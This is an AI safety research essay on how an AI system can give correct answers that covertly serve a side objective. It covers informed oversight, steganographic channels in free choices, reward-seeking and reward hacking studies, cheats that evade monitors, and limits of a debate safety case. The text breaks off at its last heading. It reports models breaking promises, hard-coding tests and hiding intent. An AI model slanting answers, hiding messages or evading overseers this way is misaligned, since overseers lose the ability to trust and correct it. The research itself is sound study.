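# Correct answers that serve a hidden objective: how optimisation produces them and how to tell them from errors

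## The problem: an answer can be correct and still serve a second aim

Most requests to an AI system have more than one acceptable answer. Two programmers asked for the same function will write different code, and most research questions can be studied with several reasonable experiments. A system with a further aim can choose the acceptable answers that advance that aim, and each answer will still pass inspection. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, have worked on this problem under several names since 2016. They want to know what an overseer (the person or system that accepts or rejects the answers) can learn about the purpose behind an answer, and what the overseer can do when the answer alone does not reveal that purpose.

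### One recommendation every Monday

Suppose an AI company wants to replace an expensive monitor, a large model that reads other models' work and flags anything suspicious, with a cheap one. Every Monday the research team asks an AI model which experiment to run next. In a typical week there are six sensible candidates, all equally informative as far as the team can judge. Three test the cheap monitor on material it handles well and three on material it handles badly. The team doesn't know beforehand which are which, but the model can predict this fairly well. Its recommendation is good advice every week, but it always picks one of the three that favour the cheap monitor. The team checks the model's reasons, finds them sound and runs the experiment. After forty weeks the team has forty accurate results, nearly all of them favourable, and it switches to the cheap monitor.

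The model here is an *optimiser*, a process that searches for outputs that score well on some measure. The team wants a true picture of the cheap monitor, but each Monday it can check only whether the recommendation is well argued and feasible. That check is a *proxy*, a measure that people use in training or checking to stand in for what they want. It produces the *visible reward*, the score that the overseer can compute for an answer. If all six candidates would get nine out of ten, the pick among them is a *free choice*, a feature of the answer that can vary without changing the visible reward by more than a small amount (the literature also says "free parameter"). The steady preference for favourable experiments comes from a *side objective*, a second aim that influences which answer the model picks and that the visible reward neither requires nor penalises.

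The "small amount" matters because a team that scores to the nearest half point won't notice when a model gives up a tenth of a point to get the experiment it favours.

The story is invented. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested four frontier models in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and confirmed no sabotage in any of them. That gives some reassurance about crude sabotage, but it is weaker evidence against sound but slanted advice, because an evaluator who judged each piece of work separately would have passed the work from all forty Mondays.

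### Three kinds of answer

One of these recommendations could be incorrect. For example, the proposed experiment might reuse material on which the company trained the cheap monitor, which would make a good result meaningless. The recommendation could also be correct with no hidden purpose, if the model took the first sensible candidate that came up. Or it could be correct with a hidden purpose, in which case the overseer may read exactly the same words, including the same reasons, as in the recommendation with no hidden purpose.

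A correctness check therefore catches only incorrect answers. Its inputs are the question and the answer, not the model's purpose in choosing that answer, so it gives the same verdict to identical answers chosen for different purposes.

Stricter checking shrinks the set of acceptable answers, but the model still has a choice unless only one answer remains. If the team learns that two of the six candidates are slightly worse than the rest, the model can still pick from the other four. Narrowing the set to one answer is unlikely for open-ended work. In UK AISI's alignment research agenda (2025), the alignment team expects the number of valid solutions to a coding or research request to grow exponentially with the length of the input. Incorrect answers are already hard to catch. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues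 (2026) gave human auditors 90 minutes with the full record of a research project. A sabotaged project drew more suspicion than an honest one only about 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

### Informed oversight

In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described this difficulty as the *informed oversight problem*, the problem of how an overseer can reward good work when its quality depends on something only its author knows. For example, a judge who wants to reward original paintings cannot tell from the canvas alone whether the painter copied a work the judge has never seen, because originality depends on how the painter made the painting.

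Jessica Taylor formalised the problem in *Informed oversight* (2016), an Arbital article written under the name jessicat. An agent A produces an output *y*, and an overseer B gives A a reward *B(y)*. B's utility function *U* assigns every output a number for how good it really is. B wants to set the rewards so that A does best by maximising *U(y)*, but B usually cannot read off *U(y)*, so the reward is an estimate of it. Taylor's condition for success is that the estimate be *efficient* relative to A, meaning that it can be wrong but A cannot predict in which direction. Then maximising the reward and maximising *U* are the same thing from A's point of view.

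The condition is hard to meet even though B is the smarter agent in this set-up. A may have had thoughts while choosing *y* that B never had, and being smarter in general does not give B those thoughts.

One of Taylor's examples is a Sudoku with many solutions. A hands in a grid with only some of the squares filled, and *U* is high if those squares belong to some full solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but B's own solutions mostly disagree with A's squares, which proves nothing because A may have been working towards a different solution. So B cannot score the partial grid. This is easy to fix, because an honest A has the full solution, and B can ask for it and check the rows, columns and boxes. A comment beneath Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that the agent can justify its answer and that it is easy to give it a reason to do so.

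Taylor's other example is a picture of a cat. *U* is high for cat pictures that contain no hidden message. Hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking output is called *steganography*. If A does it well, B cannot tell a picture with a message from one without and has to give both the same score, so A gains nothing by leaving the message out. Asking A for a justification does not help either. The method for reading out a message is a short proof that the message exists, but A has no such proof that a picture is clean. It can only claim that the picture is clean, and it could make the same claim if it had hidden a message.

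Taylor restates both examples with a *one-way function* *O*, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to invert. SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 bits, is the usual example. In the version that matches the Sudoku, *U* is high for any string *y* that equals *O*(111*x*) for some *x*, meaning that the input began with three ones. B sees 256 bits that look like noise and cannot tell whether *y* is such a string. But A knows *x* and can reveal it, and B can then confirm it by computing *O*(111*x*) once.

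In the version that matches the cat picture, *U* is high for strings that do *not* equal *O*(111*x*) for any short *x*. B wants A to produce a string at random. If "short" means at most 100 bits, there are about 2^101 possible values of *x*, and so at most about 2^101 bad strings out of 2^256. A random string is therefore practically certain to be good. But if A picks a random short *x* and returns *O*(111*x*), the string is always bad, and B cannot tell the difference. Anyone who has *x* can prove the string is bad by revealing it, whereas B would have to try all 2^101 candidates to prove by brute force that a string is good.

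The cat picture is a correct answer with a hidden purpose. It is a good picture of a cat, but A is free to choose the exact shade of each pixel and can store a message in those choices. The Monday recommendations are similar. The model can truthfully justify the experiment it recommends, at whatever length the team likes, but no short argument shows that it had no other reason for picking it. The commenter on Arbital expects realistic cases to have many arguments on both sides, and recasts the problem as how to get the system to disclose the negative arguments it has. If A also picks the output, rewarding it for disclosure gives it a reason to pick outputs with a lot to disclose.

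Taylor considers two possible solutions. B could look at A's thought process as well as at *y*, which requires B to understand something about how A works internally. Or B could require A to generate its output in a provably random way. This would work for the one-way function, where B wants a random string, but Taylor doubts that it would work for problems much different from that one. A useful research recommendation, for example, would have to be picked at random from the good ones rather than from all possible ones.

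### Low stakes and high stakes

How much a second aim matters depends on what a single answer can do. Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than the developers need to collect new data and retrain it. In a *high-stakes* setting, one decision or a handful can cause a catastrophe. A model that recommends experiments to people who then run them is plausibly a low-stakes case, while one that can alter the software that guards it is a high-stakes case.

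Christiano makes the definition precise with three quantities. Let *ρ* be the most that any one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions that pass before retraining catches up, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is a total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, of no more than about *ρk*√*T*. What makes this attractive is the square root. With *ρ* = 1 and *k* = 100, and leaving constants aside, the bound after a million decisions is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. After a hundred million decisions it is 1,000,000, or 0.01 per decision. The system errs, the developers retrain it on its errors, and the average loss shrinks towards nothing. (The proof holds for a mathematically convenient class of learning problems, the convex ones. For neural networks Christiano argues less formally that something similar should hold.)

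The argument that a few bad answers are tolerable does not extend to hidden purposes, because it assumes a perfect objective, with developers retraining on the true value of each decision. In practice they retrain on the visible reward. Retraining corrects a fault only if the fault lowers that reward, and a side objective that works through free choices barely lowers it. In the Monday example, a favourable experiment and an unfavourable one both score nine, so retraining on those scores, however often the company does it, does not push the model's pick back towards the middle. The loss per decision stays the same, and the total grows in proportion to *T*.

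Christiano does not treat low stakes as safe, either. He argues that even if safeguards forced every large change to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, AI systems could still do great damage if people could not understand the pieces.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, for instance 12 hours on a task that would take a human one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. The argument is that training keeps the share of wrong actions below some small *ε*, effective sabotage would take at least *Z* bad actions, and the agent cannot fit *Z* of them into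 one run. If the agent takes 1,000 actions and *ε* is half a percent, we would expect at most five bad actions, which is too few for effective sabotage if that takes fifty.

A paper whose statements are all true, but selected and framed to mislead, adds nothing to that count. Buhl and colleagues concede that their checks might miss true but subtly misleading claims, and they list slow sabotage by such claims among the things that could defeat the argument. Resetting the datacentre helps somewhat because it erases any notes that one run might leave for the next, but the same model starts every run, so any bias in the model remains. Copies that have never communicated can therefore all favour the same outcome, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that runs might coordinate in this way.

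The UK AISI agenda gives a related warning about guarantees that a model is "correct in all but a fraction *ε* of cases". Learning theory usually treats the failures as random, but in the worst case for safety, the model controls where they occur. A model that serves a second aim by choosing among correct answers is even harder to bound, because it doesn't need to fail at all.

### The exploitable search problem

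Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, both of AISI, gave the problem its current name, the *exploitable search problem*, in *Unexploitable search* (2025). On low-stakes tasks with many correct solutions, a misaligned system (one whose aims conflict with those of the people using it) can get away with pursuing an objective across many separate requests. It might select correct code that leaves openings for a later attack, or store messages in its outputs for later misbehaviour. They mention high-stakes tasks only in a footnote. The problem arises there too, but a method that could rule out every catastrophic answer would probably also solve it.

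Their own example is research advice. A deceptive system gives sound suggestions about which experiments to prioritise but systematically leaves out what the researchers have overlooked. A commenter beneath the post objected that this is *sandbagging*, deliberately doing worse on a task than one could. The reward would penalise the omission, because an answer that pointed out the oversight would beat one that did not, provided that the judge could recognise the point once it was made. The objection seems right about the example as worded. A reply in the same thread gives cases that the objection does not cover, including a harmful plan spread over many steps where no judge sees enough of them at once. The Monday recommendations are a case of this kind. If the team judges each week separately, no other recommendation would have scored higher in any week. A team that compared all forty might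 well start to prefer the neglected experiments.

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, asks whether one could prove that a system chooses arbitrarily among equally good options, without exploiting that freedom. Pfau and Irving call for an *unexploitable search*, a way of producing answers that scores nearly as well as before and leaves no free choice that a side objective could steer. They also give formal definitions and propose a game to enforce random choice.

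## How training on a proxy produces side objectives

Nobody at the company in the Monday example asked the model to favour the cheap monitor. If it does so anyway, the preference came from its training, and this can happen in four ways. The preference may not affect the reward, so training doesn't remove it. Training may strengthen a habit that happened to accompany high scores. The model may learn to seek the approval of whatever grades it. Developers may correct the misbehaviour they notice and leave the rest in place.

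Developers usually train a language model to predict text and then to imitate example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT). They then use *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model writes answers, a *grader* (a program, another model or a person) scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The model's *policy*, written π, gives the probability π(*y*) of each possible answer *y*.

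### What the reward leaves alone

Two policies that earn the same reward get equal reinforcement, which is why retraining on the scores would not correct the Monday model's preference.

A short calculation shows how far this goes. Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting policy π₀. (The penalty also serves as a safeguard.) Training then looks for the policy that maximises

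*J*(π) = Σ π(*y*)·*r*(*y*) − β·Σ π(*y*)·ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖π₀), which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The number β sets how large a penalty the policy π receives for diverging from π₀.

To find the maximum, define a candidate policy

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*)·exp(*r*(*y*)/β)/*Z*,

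where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = β·ln(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β·ln *Z*. Put this in place of *r*(*y*) in the formula for *J*, and π₀ cancels:

*J*(π) = β·ln *Z* − β·KL(π‖π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the one best policy. The usual way to write it is π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)·exp(*r*(*y*)/β), and the operation goes by the name of *exponential tilting*. For any two answers *a* and *b*, *Z* drops out of the ratio and leaves

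π(*a*)/π(*b*) = (π₀(*a*)/π₀(*b*))·exp((*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))/β).

So training multiplies the starting odds by a factor that depends only on the difference in reward.

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β = 0.02, a feature that adds 0.1 to the reward of any answer containing it has its odds multiplied by e⁵, or about 148, in training. A feature that began in 1% of answers, at odds of 1 to 99, ends at about 148 to 99, which is 60% of answers. A feature that adds nothing to the reward has its odds multiplied by e⁰ = 1, so its frequency stays the same whether it began in 1% of answers or 95%.

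Suppose the Monday model starts out picking a favourable experiment 95% of the time. All six candidates score nine out of ten, so after training it still picks one 95% of the time. If the favourable experiments instead scored a tenth of a point lower, which is 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, the odds would shrink by a factor of e^0.5, about 1.6, and the model would still pick one 92% of the time. If they scored a whole point lower, the share would fall to 11%. A preference can therefore survive training even if it lowers the reward, provided that the reduction is well below β.

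The formula describes the end point of an ideal training run, but real runs stop earlier, and some use no penalty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rule for how behaviours change during training under GRPO, a common RL algorithm that has the model answer the same question several times and compares the scores. Suppose a fraction *p* of the answers show some behaviour, and let *A* be their average advantage, which is how far they score above the rest of the group in standardised units. With each batch, the behaviour gains "log-weight" in proportion to *p*·*A*. A behaviour with no advantage therefore gains nothing, which agrees with the tilting formula, and a rare behaviour spreads slowly even when it scores well. The Beam team predicted how behaviours change during RL more accurately by combining this advantage with how common each behaviour was after SFT.

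A starting preference can persist even when the reward favours something else. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), agents had to learn to switch to a new rule after their own failures. When a run contained too few successful switches, training only strengthened what the model already tended to do. The better behaviour took over once successes passed a threshold.

A neutral feature can also change by chance. Each batch contains a limited number of answers, so a feature that happens to appear in a few high-scoring ones will become slightly more common. But chance is very unlikely to push hundreds of different free choices towards the same end. A reward-neutral side objective that shows up consistently across many tasks must have come from the starting model, the data or a motive the model learned elsewhere.

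### Traits that arrive with the data

The starting model is often shaped by another model, because developers commonly have an existing model, the *teacher*, write the example answers for SFT. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines three odd traits of a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through SFT but not RL: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. Deleting the examples that showed a trait often worked surprisingly badly as a way to remove it.

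Their most telling result concerns small sets of prompts. When they had a different teacher answer those prompts, the date confusion and the blackmail went away. When they deleted the prompts altogether, both traits stayed. So the traits can't have been confined to the deleted examples. Something in the rest of the teacher's answers carried them, and Engels and Nanda do not know which examples or which characteristics of the text were responsible. (Negative emotion depended less on the teacher.)

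None of these traits is itself a side objective, but a preference for one kind of experiment could presumably pass from teacher to student in the same way, through answers that an overseer would have no reason to object to individually. RL would then leave the preference in place.

Training on one narrow task can also change behaviour in unrelated settings. OpenAI notes on its alignment blog that models trained to do one bad thing, such as writing insecure code, have sometimes become misaligned more generally. When OpenAI instead rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, the models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. A model's behaviour on a task therefore depends only partly on the reward for that task.

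### Habits that accompanied a high score

A side objective may be a motive that an earlier stage of training rewarded. Suppose reviewers in that stage gave higher marks to research proposals that led to clear positive results, so the model learned to propose experiments that were likely to turn out well. Later the company changes the marking so that only soundness and feasibility count. The new marking neither rewards nor penalises the habit, so by the tilting formula the habit keeps the odds it had when the marking changed.

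The formula has no term for why an answer scored well, so training could have favoured optimistic proposals even if the reviewers didn't care about positive results. If the reviewers gave higher marks for clearer writing, and the clearly written proposals also happened to be the optimistic ones, training would have made optimism more common along with clarity.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced much of the vocabulary for this worry. The paper describes training as a search through possible networks, and the network it finds might itself carry out a search, for example by comparing plans before acting. The paper calls the training algorithm the *base optimizer* and such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. The training algorithm compares networks using the *base objective*, which programmers choose. The mesa-optimizer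 compares its own outputs using a *mesa-objective*, which is whatever objective happened to produce good performance in training rather than one that anybody chose.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to find doors in mazes. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. An agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things therefore earn identical rewards in training. If the developers later put the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might competently navigate to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent *pseudo-aligned* because its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not reliably elsewhere. They compare this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people who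 decide not to have children are acting on goals of their own.

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training could produce mesa-optimizers, but wrote that the conditions under which it does were very poorly understood. Their definition also depends on a network's internal structure, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a model is a mesa-optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very well without searching for anything. But much of the argument still applies if the network has only habits, because an agent that heads for red things out of habit ends up in the same wrong place as one that searches for them.

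A more recent paper, *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, hypothesises that training strengthens motives together with the outputs they produce. "Motives" here means high-level features inside the network that lie between the question and the choice of words. The term does not imply that the model feels anything. On this view, two copies of a model could give the same good answer from different motives, and the same reward would strengthen a different motive in each.

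### Working for the grader's approval

The standard fix for the red-door problem is to add mazes with blue doors. This may fail if the model has learned to pursue the reward itself, because a model that correctly works out what the grader rewards will also do well in the new mazes.

Researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, have tried to measure this tendency. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as *reward-seeking* to the extent that it has an internal representation of its grader and its beliefs about what will score well shape its behaviour. The definition covers both models that pursue approval as an end in itself and models that pursue it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding retraining.

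A reward-seeker and a well-meaning model behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that presented the new information as true. They didn't just put the information in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

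In the basic experiment the claims were about Python style: whether to build a list with a compact expression or an explicit loop, which quotation marks to use, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail. Working code can be written either way. Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader rewards compact expressions while users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies write compact expressions shows whether the model follows the grader or the users. Two copies are needed because a model taught only that the grader likes compact expressions may infer that users like them too. Something similar happened in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured compact expressions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and began using them.

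To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement correctly identified the authority each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of one RL run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later versions favoured the grader more than the earlier ones did. The results changed little between versions when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and EU law.

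The most striking numbers come from an honesty test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
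|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 trials. The 87% is close to how often the late version broke the promise before it read any invented documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty led it to keep its promise, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task finished.

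It is unclear how general the trend is. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and they can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents biased the result. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the work on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, but the effect did not appear. The two models differ in many ways, and nobody has yet shown which difference explains why the results differ.

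The variety of the training may affect which side objectives a model learns. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They checked it on several RL pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

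Training on many kinds of task can favour reward-seeking (working out what the grader wants) over tricks that work on only one kind. Suppose a run has 10,000 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind can be reinforced by only 100 updates, while reward-seeking can be reinforced by all 10,000. *Physics of RL* explores the same idea in a toy model, where reward-seeking can win even from a very low starting probability if the training is diverse enough. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line. The toy model shows that the mechanism is coherent, but not how strong it is in a commercial training run.

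Pursuing the visible reward counts as a side objective, in the sense used here, only when the model is wrong about how its answers are scored. Otherwise the model is pursuing what the scoring actually rewards. Suppose the Monday model believes, wrongly, that its reviewers like good news about the cheap monitor. Every candidate still scores nine, but the model uses its free choice to satisfy a preference the reviewers don't have. The Python experiment shows that beliefs about a grader can influence free choices in this way, and Højmark and colleagues note that current models make mistakes about whether a grader is present and what it rewards.

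Such a model might also pursue things other than reward on the current task. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses *fitness-seeking* for a broader family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. A fitness-seeker might want a high score on this task, or for training to reinforce each of its actions, or for the company to deploy it. These motives are less suited to a long-term plan than a single hidden goal would be. A model that cares only about today's score has no reason to care what next Monday's copy recommends, and would report that copy's misbehaviour if doing so raised its own score. The exception is a model that wants to be deployed, because it might hide other copies' misbehaviour to avoid being withdrawn.

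A *schemer*, by contrast, would perform well in training only as a means to a long-term aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect fewer schemers. A schemer needs the extra reasoning "score well, but only while it serves my goal". The exception never applies during training, so that extra reasoning may disappear and leave an ordinary fitness-seeker. The argument is plausible but far from decisive, because the tilting formula does not remove a feature merely because it adds no reward.

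### Fixing the faults that people notice

When developers find a model exploiting a reward, they add a check, lower the score for that behaviour and train again. This usually removes the behaviour, but it can allow another to develop undetected.

Suppose a coding model starts out solving problems honestly in 90% of its answers. In another 9% it uses a crude cheat, such as hard-coding the expected test results, and in the remaining 1% it uses a subtle cheat that reviewers don't recognise. Each cheat earns 0.1 more reward than an honest solution, and β is again 0.02.

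| | Honest solution | Crude cheat | Subtle cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| After training on the original reward | 6% | 85% | 9% |
| After retraining with the crude cheat penalised | 38% | under 0.1% | 62% |

For the last row, the developers restart from the starting model and change the reward so that the crude cheat scores 0.1 less than an honest solution. The crude cheat almost disappears, and the subtle one rises from 9% to 62% because the crude cheat is no longer displacing it. The penalty doesn't directly encourage the subtle cheat, since the odds between it and an honest solution are the same in both trained models. If the subtle cheat had earned no extra reward, it would have stayed at about one answer for every ninety honest ones, with or without the penalty.

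*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) treats this as natural selection acting on behaviours. Because the variants that escape a monitor are rare at first, a fix may work for some time before it fails, and a developer who tests it straight away could be misled. Selection can also act on whole models, when a company trains several versions and releases the one with the fewest detected faults. The paper cites Baker and colleagues, who studied a reasoning model that learned to hide its intent. They concluded that developers may have to avoid training strongly against what they read in a model's reasoning, and accept somewhat worse performance as a result.

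One encouraging limit of the analogy with selection is that behaviours in a neural network share the same weights, so training against the crude cheat may also weaken the subtle one. My table assumes that the subtle cheat is unaffected. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular fix also reduces faults nobody noticed, but they are difficult because the experimenter needs some way of detecting those faults.

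### One aim or a bundle of habits

Current models do misbehave to score well. Redwood Research gives the examples of writing test answers directly into code, training on the test set and playing down problems.

On one reading, a side objective is a collection of habits, each of which scored well somewhere in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the reward-seeking experiments, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. The model could do this without representing a grader. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger (writing as evhub) regards most current language models as "pretty well aligned", though he remains very worried about future ones.

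On the other reading, the separate tricks have a more unified cause. A fixed habit of breaking promises should persist whatever the model believes the grader likes, but in the late version of o3 the rate fell from 87% to 9% when that belief changed. The three Python features also tended to move together, which would be odd if each were a separate habit. And when Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, its tendency to side with the grader on compact expressions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, although measuring this involved no cheating. This tendency changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had taken up cheating less thoroughly.

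I find the second reading more convincing for the late o3 versions, at least on coding tasks, but I think the first is a better default for models in general. Redwood Research takes a middle view, that current misalignment is "still somewhat incoherent" but looks more and more like fitness-seeking. None of these results shows a model pursuing a hidden long-term goal across separate tasks.

The distinction matters when an overseer tries to intervene. If the Monday model merely has a habit of proposing experiments that tend to succeed, the team can choose the experiment at random and the habit no longer has any effect. A model that wanted the cheap monitor installed could instead slant the wording of the report or the choice of test material. Until someone intervenes, though, the habit alone is enough to produce all forty favourable results.

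## Defining a side objective without knowing what it is

The team in the Monday example would soon notice the slant if it counted how many of the recommended experiments favoured the cheap monitor, but it has no reason to count that in particular. The model could equally prefer experiments that use a lot of computing time, or ones that build on a certain researcher's work, and nobody can list every preference worth checking. Testing for side objectives in general, or proving that a system serves none, requires a definition that doesn't name a particular objective. The definition must cover both habits and deliberate aims.

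### A secret reward or a hidden message

Pfau and Irving give two definitions in *Unexploitable search*. Both start from a set of inputs *x*, a set of possible outputs *y* and a visible reward *r*(*x*, *y*). The inputs follow some probability distribution, so every agent has an average reward, E[*r*(*x*, *y*)]. Finding the very best answer to every input is usually infeasible, so the standard is the best average that an efficient agent can achieve. Call it *r*\*. An agent does its visible job if

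E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] ≥ *r*\* − ε.

The number ε makes precise the "small amount" by which a free choice may change the reward. (Here it measures lost reward, whereas in the safety case for debate it was a share of wrong actions.)

The *secret-reward definition* adds a second function *s*(*x*, *y*), and the agent chooses among the available answers to raise the average of *s* as well. For the Monday model, *s* is 1 if the experiment favours the cheap monitor and 0 if it doesn't.

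Under the *information-channel definition*, the agent holds extra bits *k*, independent of *x*, and picks *y* so that someone who sees both *x* and *y* can work out *k*. The measure is the *channel capacity* from *k* to *y* given *x*, which is the largest average number of bits an observer can learn about *k* from each answer.

Pfau and Irving care mostly about the secret reward, but any statement about it has to include *s*, which the overseer doesn't know. The information-channel definition doesn't include *s*, so it looks like a better starting point for a proof.

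### Counting the bits

If a request has 1,024 equally good answers, and the agent and a reader number them in the same way, the choice of answer conveys ten bits, because 1,024 = 2^10. Two hundred such answers convey 2,000 bits, enough for 250 characters of ordinary text, and each answer earns the full visible reward. The Monday model has only six candidates, which allows about 2.6 bits a week, or 103 bits in forty weeks.

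These are upper limits, and a real model may fall well short of them. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, another of its lists of research problems, leaves open how much a system could encode in natural language. Cryptographically strong methods of hiding a message usually need much deeper computation than a language model performs internally, so it is unclear whether a model could learn them.

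A larger ε gives the agent more answers to choose from. Suppose another 31,744 answers score 0.01 below the best ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. That makes 32,768 answers in all, or 2^15.

| Permitted average loss ε | Bits per answer | Bits over 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 0.005 | 13.5 | about 2,700 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 3,000 |

With ε = 0.005, the agent can give a lower-scoring answer half the time. The agent then gains more than half of the extra five bits, because the choice between a top answer and a lower-scoring one also carries information.

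The condition limits only the average, so the agent can also concentrate its losses in a few answers. With ε = 0.01, it may lose two points in total over 200 answers. It could give 196 perfect answers and four that each score half a point too low. That is acceptable by assumption in a low-stakes setting, but when the stakes are high, those four answers could be the ones that matter.

The same effect occurs in ordinary prediction. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) studies classifiers that perform about equally well overall but disagree about individual cases, such as whether to give a particular applicant a loan. It treats the choice of classifier as the message sent through a channel, and the classifier's prediction as the output. If the channel has a capacity of *C* bits, then 2^*C* is 1 when all the classifiers agree on a case, and equals the number of possible predictions when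 each one has a classifier that makes it with certainty. Tolerating a larger loss can only add classifiers, so 2^*C* never falls as the tolerance grows. Even a small tolerance can leave a large share of cases open to conflicting predictions.

### Would blocking messages block a secret reward?

Pfau and Irving suggest that protection against hidden messages roughly implies protection against a secret reward. They reason that if no agent can use its answers as a high-capacity channel, it will be hard for an agent to optimise some other function.

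This claim is false for a single agent. Suppose an agent always gives the good answer that scores highest on one fixed *s*. Its answer depends only on *x*, so an observer who knows *x* learns nothing about *k*, and the capacity is zero even though *s* is as high as a good answer can make it. The Monday model is such an agent if it always picks the most favourable candidate. It sends no message in forty weeks, yet all forty experiments favour the cheap monitor.

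The claim works better as a statement about a *scheme*, meaning a training method or set of rules that determines which agents can arise. Suppose a scheme permits one agent that always favours the cheap monitor and another that always favours the expensive one. Someone could then send one bit by choosing which agent to run, just as the choice of classifier is the message in Hsu and Calmon. If *k* includes the choice of agent, a scheme with low capacity cannot permit agents whose answers differ much.

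A standard theorem gives the exact relation. For a finite set of possible answers, *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves that the capacity *C* of a family of distributions equals the smallest possible worst-case divergence from a single central distribution *Q*. Applied to one question *x*, this means that every agent π that the scheme permits satisfies

KL(π‖*Q*) ≤ *C*.

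This is the same divergence that appeared in the training formula. By *Pinsker's inequality*, the probabilities that π and *Q* give to any set of answers differ by at most √(*C*/2). So if *s* runs from 0 to 1, no permitted agent can raise the average of *s* more than √(*C*/2) above its average under *Q*.

*C* is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. A capacity of ten bits gives a limit above 1, which doesn't constrain the shift. A capacity of one bit still allows a shift of up to 0.59. To hold the shift to 0.1, the scheme has to reduce the capacity to 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits, per answer. Even then, an agent could slant 20 more answers out of 200 than *Q* would. Because the limit is proportional to the square root of the capacity, making it ten times smaller requires making the capacity a hundred times smaller.

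So hidden messages and secret rewards are connected as Pfau and Irving suggest, but only for schemes that leave the agent almost no choice relative to *Q*. The theorem also does not limit how well *Q* itself serves *s*. Suppose a training method always produces the same agent, which always favours the cheap monitor. Nobody can send a message by choosing between agents, so *C* = 0. No permitted agent scores higher on *s* than *Q*, but *Q* is that same slanted agent. A small capacity does not guarantee small harm either. Schroeder de Witt (2026) points out in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that a single bit can be enough to select a damaging outcome.

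### Higher than what?

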